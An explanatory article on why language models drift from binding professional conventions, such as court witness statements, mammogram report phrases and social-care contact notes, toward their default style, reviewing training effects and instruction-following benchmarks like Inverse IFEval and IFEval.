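# Getting language models to follow binding professional conventions instead of their default style

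## What a binding convention is, with a worked example

Courts, hospitals, social services and companies set rules for the documents they accept. These rules specify a record's headings, the words it may use for a result, its date format and who vouches for each claim. Language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, can draft these documents in seconds. But training gives each model a default style, and a style that suits an email or an explanation often breaks these rules.

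A language model works on tokens, which OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) defines as small units of data such as words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, the model computes a probability for every token it knows. Software picks one token, usually a likely one, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. The probabilities come from training, in which a model learns complex relationships from very large datasets (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026).

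Suppose a draft has reached the heading "Outcome", where the template allows only the phrase "Further visit required". If most notes in the training data continue with something like "Follow-up visit in two weeks", the model may give "Follow" a higher probability than "Further". Listing the permitted phrases in the instructions will raise the probability of "Further", perhaps greatly, but it won't remove the other tokens. A model can break a rule in its input because an instruction is more text for it to take into account.

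Institutions usually put such rules in a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that comes before the user's request. Microsoft's *System prompt engineering* lists tone and response format among the things a system prompt can control. According to the entry *system prompt* on Real Python, a programming tutorial site, OpenAI now calls this message "developer" and keeps "system" for its own rules. Anthropic's *System prompts* describes the system prompt that opens every conversation in the company's own apps. Lawfare quotes a line from Claude Opus 4.5's system prompt that instructs the model to drop bullet points, headers and bold type whenever a user asks for minimal formatting. OpenAI ranks developers' instructions above its own style guidelines, so an institution's rules should in principle always override the default style. But OpenAI also admits that its deployed models do not yet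 fully match the document that sets out this ranking.

Linguists use the word "register" for the variety of language that goes with a purpose or situation, such as the prose of a contract or the talk of old friends. In 1988 Douglas Biber analyzed how 67 features of grammar and vocabulary occur together across 23 registers and found six underlying dimensions. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) describes one that runs from "involved" to "informational" text, roughly from conversation to dense reports. A text's score on a dimension is a weighted sum of its features, and *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* (2026) applies Biber's published weights to the output of models. *ChatGPT-generated texts show authorship traits that identify them as non-human* (2025) found that ChatGPT levels out the differences between registers on one such dimension. A model's default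 register is the vocabulary, tone, layout and structure it uses when nobody tells it how to write. This is slightly broader than the linguists' sense because it includes bullet points and bold type.

A binding convention is a rule about how to write a document, set by someone with authority over that document, and breaking it makes the document unacceptable. It is stricter than register, which is a matter of tendencies. A court would not reject a witness statement for using fewer nouns than usual, for example. The full set of binding conventions for one kind of document is its specification.

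The Ministry of Justice's *Practice Direction 32* comes close to a complete specification for witness statements in the civil courts of England and Wales. If a statement does not comply in its form, the court may refuse to admit it as evidence and may refuse the costs of preparing it, though a judge may also admit it despite the defect. So "unacceptable" means that the authority is entitled to reject the document, even if it sometimes chooses not to. A specification can also contain advice that is not binding, such as the direction's statement that it is "usually convenient" to tell events in chronological order.

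### Six kinds of rule

Rules of structure set the parts of a document and often their order. A witness statement needs a heading with the title of the proceedings, a block of details in the top right-hand corner and numbered paragraphs. The States of Guernsey's *Recording policy* requires child social workers to record the date, time, place and purpose of every visit, who was present, and what they discussed, observed and decided.

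Some conventions prescribe the exact wording at certain points in a document. Under US federal rules on reports of mammograms, X-ray images of the breast, a physician who has completed the work-up must summarize the findings in one of seven set phrases, among them "Negative", "Probably Benign" and "Suspicious" (eCFR's *§ 900.12 Quality standards* has the full list). The profession has a number code for most of these categories, but the American College of Radiology's *Mammography FAQ* explains that regulators require only the text. In its guidance on an older set of six phrases, Iowa HHS, the state's health department, allowed no substitutes except a short list of approved equivalents.

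Format conventions cover surface details such as layout, numerals and abbreviations. Witness statements have dates in figures and a 3.5 cm margin. Camden Council's *Ways of writing* (2023), a guide for child social workers in London, has them write "cannot" instead of "can't" where possible and spell out an unfamiliar abbreviation the first time they use it.

Rules of stance concern who vouches for a statement and whether it is a fact or a view. A witness must separate what they know themselves from what they have heard or believe, and must give the source of any hearsay. Devon County Council wants case records to keep fact, opinion and third-party contributions apart. Locke (2022), writing for a law firm, explains that a witness statement for a trial in the business courts must not comment on the meaning or significance of other evidence. In a 2022 case in the records of the National Archives,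 a defendant asked the High Court to order the other side to redraft a statement or have it struck out, partly because it drew a narrative from the documents.

A conditional rule applies only when its condition is met. If a physician cannot yet give a final assessment of a mammogram, the report must include one of two "Incomplete" phrases and state the reasons. If a witness statement is in a foreign language, the party relying on it must have it translated and must file the foreign-language statement with the court.

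Rules of conduct govern what the writer does, and sometimes require an action other than writing. The social care policy *Case Recording Policy and Procedure* gives workers 72 hours to finalise an entry, but requires them to immediately record and report any safeguarding issue, a sign that somebody may be at risk of harm. These rules are borderline binding conventions because they determine whether and when to write as much as how. They still belong in the specification because the institution gives them to the writer along with the template.

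### An invented contact note

The template, family and staff in this example are fictional, but most of the rules have a counterpart in the real policies above. A social worker, Amina Shah, has visited a family and typed some rough notes. A model has to turn them into a contact note, which is the record of a single contact with a family. Its system prompt contains eight rules.

| Rule | Requirement | Kind |
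|---|---|---|
| R1 | Five headings in this order: Contact details, Home, School, Analysis, Outcome | Structure |
| R2 | Under "Outcome", one of four phrases: "No further action", "Further visit required", "Refer to another service", "Urgent review" | Prescribed wording |
| R3 | Dates as DD/MM/YYYY | Format |
| R4 | No bullet points | Format |
| R5 | Attribute every fact to the person who said or observed it | Stance |
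| R6 | No interpretation outside "Analysis" | Stance |
| R7 | Write "Not discussed" under a heading where nothing is known | Conditional |
| R8 | If anyone discloses harm to a child, stop drafting and notify the duty manager, Ruth Okafor | Conduct |

Shah jotted down these notes: "12/03/2026, 4pm, home visit. Mum (Dana Reid) and Leo, 8. Dana: Leo sleeping better since he got own room. Leo: 'I like my new room.' Kitchen clean, food in fridge. No worries about the home, new room seems to be helping. Ran out of time for school, ask when I go back 26/03/2026."

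A note in the typical assistant style might look like this:

> **Home Visit Summary (12/03/2026)**
>
> The visit with Dana Reid and her son Leo, 8, went well overall.
>
> - **Sleep:** Leo is sleeping better now that he has his own room, which he likes.
> - **Home environment:** The kitchen was clean and there was food in the fridge, which shows that Dana is meeting Leo's basic needs.
>
> **Next steps:** Follow-up visit on 26/03/2026.

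It breaks six of the eight rules. The headings are the model's own (R1), "Follow-up visit" is not a permitted outcome (R2), and there are bullet points (R4). It states as fact that Leo is sleeping better, which Shah knows only from Leo's mother (R5). "Went well overall" and "shows that Dana is meeting Leo's basic needs" are interpretation in the wrong place (R6), and school is left out (R7). The dates are right (R3), but only because the jottings already had them in the right form. R8 does not apply because nobody disclosed any harm.

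Here is a note that keeps the rules:

> **Contact details**
>
> I, Amina Shah (social worker), visited the family home on 12/03/2026 at 16:00. I saw Dana Reid (mother) and her son Leo (aged 8).
>
> **Home**
>
> Ms Reid said that Leo has slept better since he got his own room. Leo said, "I like my new room." I saw a clean kitchen and food in the fridge.
>
> **School**
>
> Not discussed
>
> **Analysis**
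>
> I have no worries about the home, and the new room seems to be helping Leo. I ran out of time to ask about school and will ask on 26/03/2026.
>
> **Outcome**
>
> Further visit required

If the jottings also included the line "Leo says his uncle hit him on Sunday," the model should stop under R8 and send a message to Okafor. Writing the note instead would breach the rule, even if every heading were in place.

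### Which rules a program can check

Some of the eight rules need only a checker, a program that uses no model to test whether a draft follows a rule. For R1, it compares the headings with a list. For R2, it looks for an exact match with one of four strings. For R3, it searches for dates in any form other than the required one, and for R4, it looks for bullet marks at the start of a line. These checks can't determine whether the content is right. For example, "No further action" passes R2 even when a child plainly needs another visit.

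R5 and R6 need judgement. A program can count how often "said" appears, but the count doesn't show whether the mother or the boy was speaking, or whether a sentence without "said" needed a source. Even with the compliant note, two careful managers could disagree about whether "a clean kitchen" is something Shah saw or her opinion of what she saw.

R7 and R8 each have a part that a program can check and a part that needs judgment. A checker can confirm that an otherwise empty section contains exactly "Not discussed", but somebody has to read the jottings to know whether the section should have been empty. Likewise, a checker can confirm from a log that the model stopped and Okafor got a message, but it is much harder to tell whether there was harm to report. "My uncle hit me" is clear enough, but "I go to my room when he gets loud" may or may not indicate harm.

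*Not Self-Decidable* (Rhodes, 2026) makes the same distinction with two examples. A few lines of code can check that "logs are retained for twenty-four months", but no code can establish that "the disclosure is adequate". To see whether models could do this sorting, Rhodes had four of them label 832 single conditions as one type or the other. On clear cases they agreed almost perfectly, with a kappa (a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 when perfect) of 0.92 to 0.99. On conditions from regulatory texts, kappa fell to between 0.20 and 0.50.

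On the working rules of an AI agent, all four models leaned towards calling judgement rules checkable, and GPT-4o did so for 71% of them. Rhodes's explanation is that such rules read as if they were mechanical, as R5 does. The answer key for the real texts also came from a language model, so the error rates are less reliable than the disagreement between models, which can be measured without a key. A person can sort the rules in an eight-rule specification in a few minutes.

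### Why an accurate note can still be unusable

The assistant-style note is pleasant to read and doesn't contradict the jottings, but it causes problems for the people who have to use it. Camden Council says the readers of a social work record include the courts, inspectors, other professionals and the child, who may ask for the file years later. The States of Guernsey warn staff that most of their documents can end up before a court or tribunal.

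A year later, a court may want to know how Leo was sleeping that March. The note states as fact that he was sleeping better, so a reader cannot see that the only source was his mother, whose care of him may by then be in dispute. The reader also cannot tell whether school was fine or Shah never asked about it. Courts take missing sources seriously. Civil Litigation Brief's *Giving the source of information and belief in witness statements* (2021) describes a case against National Westminster Bank in which the bank had to fix its witness statements and supply the sources before a second judgment.

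A record can follow the rules and still be poor. *What makes an effective case record* (2019), from Ofsted, which inspects children's services in England, describes recording systems whose built-in order of steps can produce misleading chronologies, and workers who paste in old text instead of writing their own analysis. A contact note that follows the rules could have the same faults.

Prescribed wording can also trigger other duties. Under the eCFR rules, a clinic normally has 30 days to send a patient a plain-language summary of a mammogram. If the assessment is "Suspicious" or "Highly Suggestive of Malignancy", the clinic has seven days from the final reading. A report that described "findings that raise real concern about cancer" might be true and clear to a doctor, but a clinic that tracks deadlines by the prescribed phrases could apply the 30-day deadline to that patient.

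## How training sets a default style, and what happens when a rule opposes it

The assistant-style note about Leo had a title, bold labels, bullet points and a "Next steps" line that nobody had asked for. Models pick up habits like these in training, which usually consists of pretraining, supervised fine-tuning and preference training, in that order.

### What each stage of training adds

In pretraining, developers adjust a model's internal numbers so that it gets better at predicting each next token in an enormous collection of text. The result, called a base model, can continue text in almost any register because the collection includes contracts, forum posts, news and computer code. It has no settled way of answering people, but it has learned which register goes with which context.

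In *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse*, Mahapatra (2026) argues that this already explains much of the later style. People mostly ask an assistant to explain or analyze something, and explanatory documents have more headings and lists than stories do. The model therefore draws on a narrow part of what it learned. Structure also tends to reinforce itself, since one heading makes another more likely, whereas a semicolon barely affects what follows. This explanation fits the paper's measurements, but Mahapatra did not test it by intervening on a model.

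In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the base model on pairs of requests and good answers. Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025) report in *Inverse IFEval* that the people who write these answers follow an "idealized paradigm" of standard formats, correct facts and readable prose. If a request calls for advice from several angles, the standards typically require bullet points or paragraphs. Code comes with comments, and spelling mistakes are rare. A model trained on many tidy summaries with bold labels is likely to put a bold label in Leo's note. The team based its description of the answers on its own work with such data and its reading of common datasets. It did not test whether changing the training answers would change the model's style.

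In preference training, reviewers or another model compare two answers to the same request, and training makes answers like the preferred one more likely. This can strengthen any feature that reviewers reward, even one they never noticed. *One Token Away from Collapse* (Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) traces the cheerful opener ("Certainly!", "Great question!") to this stage. Kirk and colleagues, cited by Mahapatra, found that preference training makes a model's outputs less varied than supervised fine-tuning alone. This could make the model less likely to follow a template that needs something unusual, such as a section containing only the words "Not discussed".

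Papers call a model "instruction-tuned" once it has had supervised fine-tuning, often with preference training on top.

### Measuring the default register

Mahapatra counted 24 features in the output of 13 models, including versions of Claude, GPT and Gemini. Each model wrote 1,000 texts in reply to 15 prompts, such as a request to analyze the benefits and drawbacks of remote work. For the baseline, Mahapatra took samples of 100,000 documents from large collections of training text. On average, 19.9 of the 24 features differed from their baseline rates by more than 10%. The table shows some of the averages.

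| Feature | Average rate (baseline = 1) |
|---|---|
| Headings marked with a # sign | 169 |
| "In conclusion" | 50 |
| "Delve into" | 37 |
| Bullet points | 31 |
| Numbered lists | 19 |
| "However" at the start of a sentence | 3.3 |
| Hedges such as "might" and "perhaps" | 0.83 |
| Formal connectives such as "furthermore" | 0.80 |
| Em dashes | 0.18 |
| Semicolons | 0.03 |

The directions of these differences are more believable than their sizes. One small model, OLMo-1B-Instruct, produced headings at about 2,100 times its baseline rate, while the other twelve models averaged about 8 times theirs. The 2,100 figure also depends on the choice of baseline. Mahapatra compared the OLMo models with their training data, Dolma, where such headings are about 800 times rarer than in the Pile, the baseline for most of the other models. Against the Pile, the same output would be about 2.6 times the baseline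 rate.

Other ratios have similar problems. Claude Haiku's rate for bullet points is 139 times that of the Pile, which, taken at face value, would make about one token in six a list mark. Semicolons are six times as common in the Pile as in Dolma, probably partly because the Pile contains computer code, so any ordinary essay would seem to avoid them when compared with the Pile.

In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) used a better baseline, the revisions the same writers made without a model. They started from 86 student essays on self-driving cars, written in 2021, before ChatGPT. Each student had revised their essay after receiving an expert's comments. The researchers gave the same drafts and comments to three models (GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku) and compared the models' revisions with the students'.

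The students' revisions typically changed the share of any part of speech by less than 5%. When asked for a general revision, the models cut pronouns by 40% to 60% and added 57% to 90% more adjectives. Asking for minimal edits reduced these changes only a little, with pronouns still falling by 31% to 56% and adjectives rising by 40% to 87%. The models also used more emotional words, both positive and negative, and more words typical of formal analysis.

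In a second experiment, 100 people wrote about whether money leads to happiness, and 55 of them could use GPT-4o mini. Compared with essays by people without a model, essays by heavy users had about half as many pronouns, 14% more nouns and 33% more adjectives. This agrees with the revision study but is weaker evidence, because participants chose how much to use the model, and the heavy users may have written differently even without it.

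If a model changes "I saw a clean kitchen" to "The kitchen was clean" in a contact note, it removes the source of the observation and breaks R5. Adjectives the model adds can introduce opinions, which R6 allows only under "Analysis". A model asked to correct grammar can also change the substance. One student had concluded that "perhaps America is not ready for self-driving cars". Claude Haiku dropped the "perhaps" and added "until we can implement them efficiently to truly reap their advantages".

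The studies disagree about some features. Abdulhai and colleagues found a shift towards formal prose, while Mahapatra's models used slightly fewer formal connectives than the baseline. Mahapatra also found em dashes, which many readers take as a sign of AI writing, at less than a fifth of the baseline rate, although GPT-4o mini, the highest, used them at 1.29 times the baseline. None of Mahapatra's models began a sentence with "Certainly", which Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues treat as a typical opener. The tasks, models and baselines differ enough to account for these disagreements. An institution that wants to know which of its rules the default style breaks will learn more from running its own model on its own template than from a published list of "AI words".

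It is also unclear how much of the default comes from each stage of training. Mahapatra compared four base models with their instruction-tuned versions, found no statistically significant difference and concluded that instruction tuning is not the cause. That conclusion is too strong, because the average ratio rose in three of the four pairs, in one of them from 8 to 105, and a test on 24 very uneven ratios could easily miss a large effect. Still, the base models already differed from the baseline on 15 to 20 features, so instruction tuning can't be the whole explanation.

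### Inverse IFEval: instructions that reverse training habits

A default style matters for binding conventions only if it persists after someone gives the model a rule against it. Zhang and colleagues, from ByteDance and three Chinese universities, built a test of this by listing habits that supervised fine-tuning instils and writing instructions that require the opposite. The test has 1,012 questions in 23 subject areas, half in English and half in Chinese. Experts wrote the first examples, models generated more, and people checked them.

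The table shows the eight types and the English scores of three of the 22 models. A judge model, a language model that assesses the output of other models, assigned the scores.

| Type | Questions | Example of what the model must do | o3-high | GPT-5-high | Claude 4 Sonnet (thinking) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question correction | 90 | Point out that none of the options is right | 56.67 | 60.00 | 21.48 |
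| Intentional textual flaws | 86 | Put a set number of typos in each sentence | 88.37 | 83.72 | 81.40 |
| Code without comments | 198 | Write working code and nothing else | 82.93 | 83.74 | 81.30 |
| Counter-conventional formatting | 82 | Give ten pieces of advice with no list or paragraph breaks | 68.35 | 72.73 | 49.66 |
| Deliberately incorrect answers | 186 | Get only five of ten easy questions right | 78.85 | 75.27 | 78.85 |
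| Instructional induction | 154 | Answer a simple question that looks like a classic puzzle | 70.56 | 64.94 | 57.58 |
| Mid-turn instruction modification | 108 | Obey only the last of several changing instructions | 84.57 | 78.40 | 65.43 |
| Counterfactual answering | 108 | Answer from a passage that contains a false statement | 82.10 | 76.54 | 80.86 |
| Overall | 1,012 | | 75.66 | 73.72 | 64.00 |

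OpenAI's o3-high had the highest overall score in both English (75.66) and Chinese (76.52). The lowest English score was 30.43, for Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, a small open model from Alibaba.

Counter-conventional formatting is the type closest to rules such as R4, the ban on bullet points. GPT-5-high had the highest English score on it, 72.73, and 15 of the 22 models scored below 50. The English half has only 41 such questions, so a gap of a few points means little, but GPT-5-high scored 23 points above Claude 4 Sonnet.

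The team told GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, to describe at least 23 high-protein foods and to "strictly avoid using bullet point format". It wrote a numbered list, which counts as a failure on the benchmark, though a literal reader could say that a numbered list has no bullet points. R4 has the same ambiguity, which the wording "no lists of any kind" would remove.

In a question-correction example, Claude 4 Opus had to find the weight of an empty cup. It calculated 75 grams, found that this was not among the four options, and chose 45. A template with a closed list of outcomes could cause the same error. If none of the four phrases under "Outcome" fits the visit, a model may pick the closest one without mentioning the problem.

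### Why thinking helps, and what repeated tries show

"Thinking" models write out some reasoning before they answer, while instruct models answer directly. In the Qwen3 family, the thinking version of the largest model scored 54.22 in English and the instruct version scored 40.28. The gap was wider on formatting, at 57.91 against 21.72. These are separately trained models, so something other than thinking could contribute to the difference. ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-1.6 allows a cleaner comparison because thinking can be switched on or off in the same model, and it scored higher with thinking on. Zhang and colleagues suggest that thinking lets a model detect and correct the habit. Thinking does not help with every task. On question correction, the largest Qwen3 instruct model scored 34.81 and the thinking version scored 5.93.

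The team also drew 32 answers to each question and kept the best one. Four of the five models they tried this with scored about 90 or more. The models could usually write a compliant answer, but habit often made another answer more likely. These scores are probably a little high because, although the judge models agreed with human experts 98% of the time after tuning, they had 32 chances per question to pass a bad answer.

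### Later scores, and whether the test matters in practice

Zhang and colleagues tested models from 2025, and ByteDance has since published scores for newer ones. Its *Seed2.0 Model Card* (2026) gives 80.9 for Gemini 3 Flash, 77.1 for Seed2.0 Lite, 74.8 for GPT-5 mini and 69.3 for Seed2.0 Mini. In the *Seed1.8 Model Card* (2026), five models score between 70.2 and 80.6, with Seed1.8 second. A results table from ByteDance Seed, the company's research group, gives Seed2.0 Pro 78.9. If the scoring stayed the same, the top score has risen by about five points since Zhang and colleagues' tests, and models from late 2026 could well do better. These are overall scores, so they don't show whether formatting improved.

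Zhang and colleagues concede that their instructions need not be useful in practice. They compare the test to an IQ test, whose puzzles rarely come up in daily life but still measure something general. The comparison is only partly convincing. IQ tests work because people who do well on one kind of puzzle tend to do well on others, but the models' scores here are less consistent. GPT-OSS-120B scored 71.72 on formatting and 32.62 on giving deliberately incorrect answers, while Doubao-Seed-1.6 scored 40.40 and 83.15.

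Two of the question types ask for wrong answers or a fixed number of typos. They make up 27% of the questions, and no court or hospital wants either, so the formatting score is a better guide than the total for professional documents. Counterfactual answering is also relevant. In one question, a passage attributes *The Hound of the Baskervilles* to H. G. Wells, and the model must answer "Wells". A model writing a contact note likewise has to record what Leo's mother said, even if it has reason to think she was wrong.

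### How a small rule can shrink the whole answer

A model can also obey a rule but give a less complete answer. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues asked seven instruction-tuned models 40 questions, such as how vaccines work, with and without one extra rule. Each rule was small, like avoiding commas or the word "the". The models mostly obeyed, but when GPT-4o compared the answers side by side, it rated those written under a rule 17% to 48% less comprehensive, depending on the model. Ten human evaluators, who did not know which answer was which, found losses of 17%, 27% and 47% in the three models they assessed.

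The team then tried four rules that a company might really set, on two small open models.

| Rule | Loss of comprehensiveness, Llama 3.1 8B | Loss of comprehensiveness, Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Professional tone | 12.6% | 20.2% |
| No conversational opener | 17.6% | 40.4% |
| Hedged, cautious language | 26.4% | 26.8% |
| Plain language | 33.1% | 50.1% |

The plain-language row is hard to interpret because plain language may inherently leave out technical detail. The opener result is strange because the rule forbids only opening phrases such as "Certainly!", yet Qwen's average answer fell from 448 words to 113.

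Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues think an opener such as "Certainly!" triggers a learned template for a long, thorough answer. If the opener usually came before such answers in training, writing it makes one more likely. In a related analysis of word and punctuation bans, the answers with and without the rule diverged within the first one to three tokens.

The experiment shows that adding the rule caused the loss, because nothing else in the prompt changed. The missing opener may not be the reason, though, since Qwen may have treated "no preamble" as a request to be brief. One way to test this would be to let the model write its opener and delete it afterwards.

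The models could still write a full answer. When they answered freely and then rewrote the answer under the rule, Llama kept 96% of the original length, against 49% when it had to answer and follow the rule at once. Mistral 7B kept 91% instead of 52%, and Qwen 59% instead of 13%. Drafting a contact note from jottings is more like rewriting, since the content is already there. The loss may therefore be smaller than for open questions, but the study did not test this.

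Instruction tuning seems to cause much of the problem. Under the same rules, the base version of Llama lost 8% and the tuned version lost 26%. Qwen's base version gained 7%, while its tuned version lost 48%. The difference was much smaller for Mistral, whose base version lost 11% and tuned version 17%. However, the base models gave poorer answers even without the rules, so they had less to lose. The comparison also can't separate the effects of supervised fine-tuning from those of preference training. Together with Mahapatra's results, it suggests that a model gets part of its default style in pretraining and comes to depend on that style later.

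Someone who sees only the shortened answer may not notice that anything is missing. When GPT-4o mini judged Llama's answers one at a time, it found an average drop in quality of 3.5%. When it saw both versions together, it found a 23.4% drop in comprehensiveness. Similarly, a manager who reads a finished contact note without the jottings may not notice what was left out.

A ban on lists did less damage than most of the other rules, which is encouraging for R4. On average, answers under the ban kept 89% of their original length but only 58% of the original factual claims. Two unrestricted answers to the same question would also differ in their claims, so part of that difference is ordinary variation.

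Larger models did not lose less. Llama 3.3 70B lost 35%, more than the 8B version. But none of the seven models is among the leading models of 2026, and those may not lose as much.

### What happens inside a model when instructions conflict

While a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Researchers can train a probe, a simple statistical model, to predict something about the coming answer from these numbers. A successful probe shows that the activations contain that information, but not that the model uses it.

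Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues trained probes to predict the length of an answer before the model had written any of it. In five instruction-tuned models, the probes explained between 51% and 94% of the variation in length. The team takes this as a sign that the model has already planned a short answer, but a simpler explanation is that the probes detected rules in the prompts. Two thirds of the prompts contained a rule, and the rules made answers shorter, so detecting the rule would be enough to predict length well. A probe that did only this would also do worse on base models, as these probes did, because the rules affected base models' answers less.

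Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Choose Sides*, went further and changed the activations. They wrote 41 pairs of opposing instructions, such as bulleted against numbered lists, and put one in the system prompt and the other in the user's request. A checker scored each answer. With no conflict, all eight models followed the system prompt's rule at least about 94% of the time. These scores are far higher than the formatting scores on Inverse IFEval, probably because many of the rules, such as starting with "Hello", don't oppose a strong habit.

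When the user asked for the opposite of what the system prompt said, models followed the system prompt in 10% (Llama 3.1 8B) to 96% (the best model) of their answers. If an institution used that Llama model and a social worker typed "just give me bullets", the model would probably follow that request instead of R4.

The researchers also put both instructions in the user's message, to test whether placement in the system prompt gives a rule extra weight. For Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, it raised compliance by 45 percentage points, but for the two Llama models it lowered compliance by 26 and 29 points.

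Before Llama 3.1 8B generated its first token, a probe on its activations predicted with 97% accuracy which of two conflicting rules the model would follow, where guessing would give 50%. Predictions based only on which rules were involved and how the prompts were worded reached 80%, so the activations added 17 percentage points. This is a correlation and doesn't show that the activations cause the model to follow one rule over the other.

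To test causation, the researchers added a fixed set of numbers to the model's activations while it wrote, a technique called steering. On four of the conflicts, this raised the share of answers that followed the system prompt from 13% to 53%. The prompts were the same, so the change in activations caused the change in behavior. But compliance hardly changed in two of the eight combinations, and the set of numbers that best predicted whether the model would comply raised compliance only to 16%.

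*From Behavior to Mechanism* (Jalal-Kamali, 2026) causally tests a different choice, whether to answer a request or ask a clarifying question first. Llama 3.3 70B asked a question on 42 of 100 mildly awkward requests. On a test set of 50, steering the model toward asking raised the rate from 40% to 86%, and steering it away from asking cut the rate to zero. Removing the relevant pattern from the activations also reduced questions, from 21 to 9 in one set of 50 requests and from 23 to 5 in another. Removing a random pattern made almost no difference.

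Both experiments show that activations can control how a model responds, at least in two Llama models. Neither tested a rule that opposes only the model's habit, without a conflicting instruction from the user, which is the usual situation when a model fills in a template. We don't yet know whether a similar pattern controls bullet points and bold labels.

### When a model follows a style for only part of an answer

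Jalal-Kamali also gave six models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, 20 short tasks with a requested style. The models judged each other's answers, labelling an answer a "partial match" if it adopted the style in some parts and went back to the default register in others. Every model adopted the requested style on at least 18 of the 20 tasks, compared with at most five without the request. These models therefore seldom fall back on the default when the text is short and there is a single request.

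Lapses are more likely when a rule applies to every word. In one Inverse IFEval example, Claude 4 Opus had to describe China's Grand Canal and add the letter "b" to the end of each word. It missed only one word in the opening lines ("Theb Grandb Canalb isb") but several in a single later sentence. If Mahapatra is right that structure reinforces itself, formatting lapses could be especially prone to building up, because one default heading would make the next more likely. A longer document also gives a model more chances to break the rule.

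Jalal-Kamali's standard is looser than a binding convention. The judges scored each answer by its dominant style, so an answer with one sentence in a different style still counted as a full match. In Leo's note, a single sentence such as "This shows that Dana is meeting Leo's basic needs" would break R6.

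## How rule-following is measured

A test has to check each rule separately to catch a single sentence that breaks one. Most of the evidence comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a method for scoring the answers.

### From an instruction to a score

*IFHierBench* (Mao and Chen, 2026) illustrates the conversion with a request for a news brief. The model must return a headline and a list of three bullets as JSON, a data format in which every value has a name. The headline must include "report" and "policy" and have at most 60 characters, and each bullet must have at most 15 words. The checker first tries to read the answer as JSON and looks for the names of the headline and the list. It then searches the headline for the two words and counts its characters, the bullets, and the words in each bullet. Each test is scored as pass or fail.

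A rule such as "keep a calm tone" has no equivalent test, so benchmark designers turn it into a yes-or-no question, called a rubric item, for a judge model or a person to answer.

The per-rule pass rate is the share of individual rules that a model satisfies, counted over all its outputs. The all-rules pass rate is the share of outputs that satisfy every rule. Papers also call the first "instruction-level", "constraint-level" or "loose", and the second "prompt-level", "task-level" or "strict". The all-rules rate matters more for a binding specification, because a single breach can make a document unacceptable.

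A model's probability of following every rule is usually much lower than its probability of following a single rule. If it follows each of n rules with probability p, and breaking one rule doesn't affect its chance of breaking the others, it follows all of them with probability pⁿ.

| Per-rule pass rate | All-rules rate, 8 rules | All-rules rate, 40 rules |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 43% | 1% |
| 95% | 66% | 13% |
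| 99% | 92% | 67% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 96% |

At 95% per rule, a third of eight-rule notes contain a breach, and so do seven in eight documents with forty rules.

Real failures are not independent, so the per-rule pass rate doesn't determine the share of outputs that follow every rule. Suppose a model writes 20 contact notes under eight rules and fails 8 of the 160 checks, a per-rule pass rate of 95%. The share of notes that follow every rule is 95% if one note breaks all eight rules, but 60% if eight notes break one rule each.

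Failures with a common cause occur together in the same answer. The assistant-style note about Leo broke R1, R2 and R4 because the model defaulted to one familiar layout. In Mao and Chen's scoring, an answer that isn't valid JSON also fails every rule about the headline and the bullets. Competing rules spread failures across answers, as when a word limit leaves no room to attribute every fact.

*EnterpriseRAG* (Miao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found that its best model satisfied 83.8% of rules but all of them in only 26.8% of its answers. The number of rules is enough to explain this 57-point gap, which the paper attributes to a failure to combine rules. The tasks have 8.4 rules on average, and a model that satisfied each rule independently 83.8% of the time would satisfy all of them in about 23% of its answers.

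In *COMPLEXIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), failures clustered on the same responses more than they would by chance. Across 14 models, the average rate of following every rule fell from 33.4% with one rule to 20.5% with two and 12.5% with three. If failures were independent, the rates for two and three rules would be 11.2% and 3.7%. The team kept only tasks that a strong model had solved at least once in eight tries, which probably removed the hardest combinations and may account for part of the difference.

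### IFEval, and two reasons to distrust a high score

Zhou and colleagues released IFEval in 2023. *LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first benchmark to make instruction-following measurable. Each of its 541 prompts contains one to three rules that a program can check, such as a word count or a required keyword. Leading models now have little room to improve on it. Xu and colleagues say frontier models score close to perfect, and Mao and Chen report scores above 80% even for some models with fewer than 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

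A model can follow instructions in one prompt and fail on a near copy of it. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with "cousin" prompts for IFEval, which express a similar request with small differences in wording, context or task. Across 46 models, scores fell by up to 61.8%, though that is the worst case and not a typical loss. This matters for a template such as a contact note, because the system prompt stays the same while the jottings change with every visit. One good test note is therefore weak evidence that later notes will follow the template.

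A model can also comply with a rule by coincidence, as happened with the dates in the assistant-style note. In *Harness-IF*, Huang, Que and colleagues (2026) tried to separate coincidence from rule-following in coding agents, which are models that edit software over many steps. They ran nine models on tasks with a rule withheld to see what the models did by default, and used their own labels where those runs left gaps. All 12 models they then tested scored lower on rules that opposed the default than on rules overall, by 3.6 to 7.4 percentage points. This agrees with Inverse IFEval's finding that models have trouble following instructions that go against their habits, though the average gap of 5.8 points is modest. The average gap was 13.1 points where only programs checked compliance, but that figure comes from a different mix of rules.

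### The number of rules and their order

Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (2025), in *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*, varied the number of rules but not their type. They asked twenty models to write a business report containing between 10 and 500 specified words, with a separate instruction for each word. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 followed nearly every instruction until there were 150 or more, and then the share they followed declined. For GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the share fell steadily from the start. For Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 4 Scout, it fell early and levelled off at 7% to 15%.

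The best score at 500 rules was 68%, measured as the share of individual rules followed. When there were many rules, most errors were omissions of the required word, and relatively few were wrong forms such as "accountable" for "accountability". Keyword rules are among the easiest to follow because including one word seldom prevents a model from including another, so forty rules from a court's practice direction would be harder to follow than forty keyword rules.

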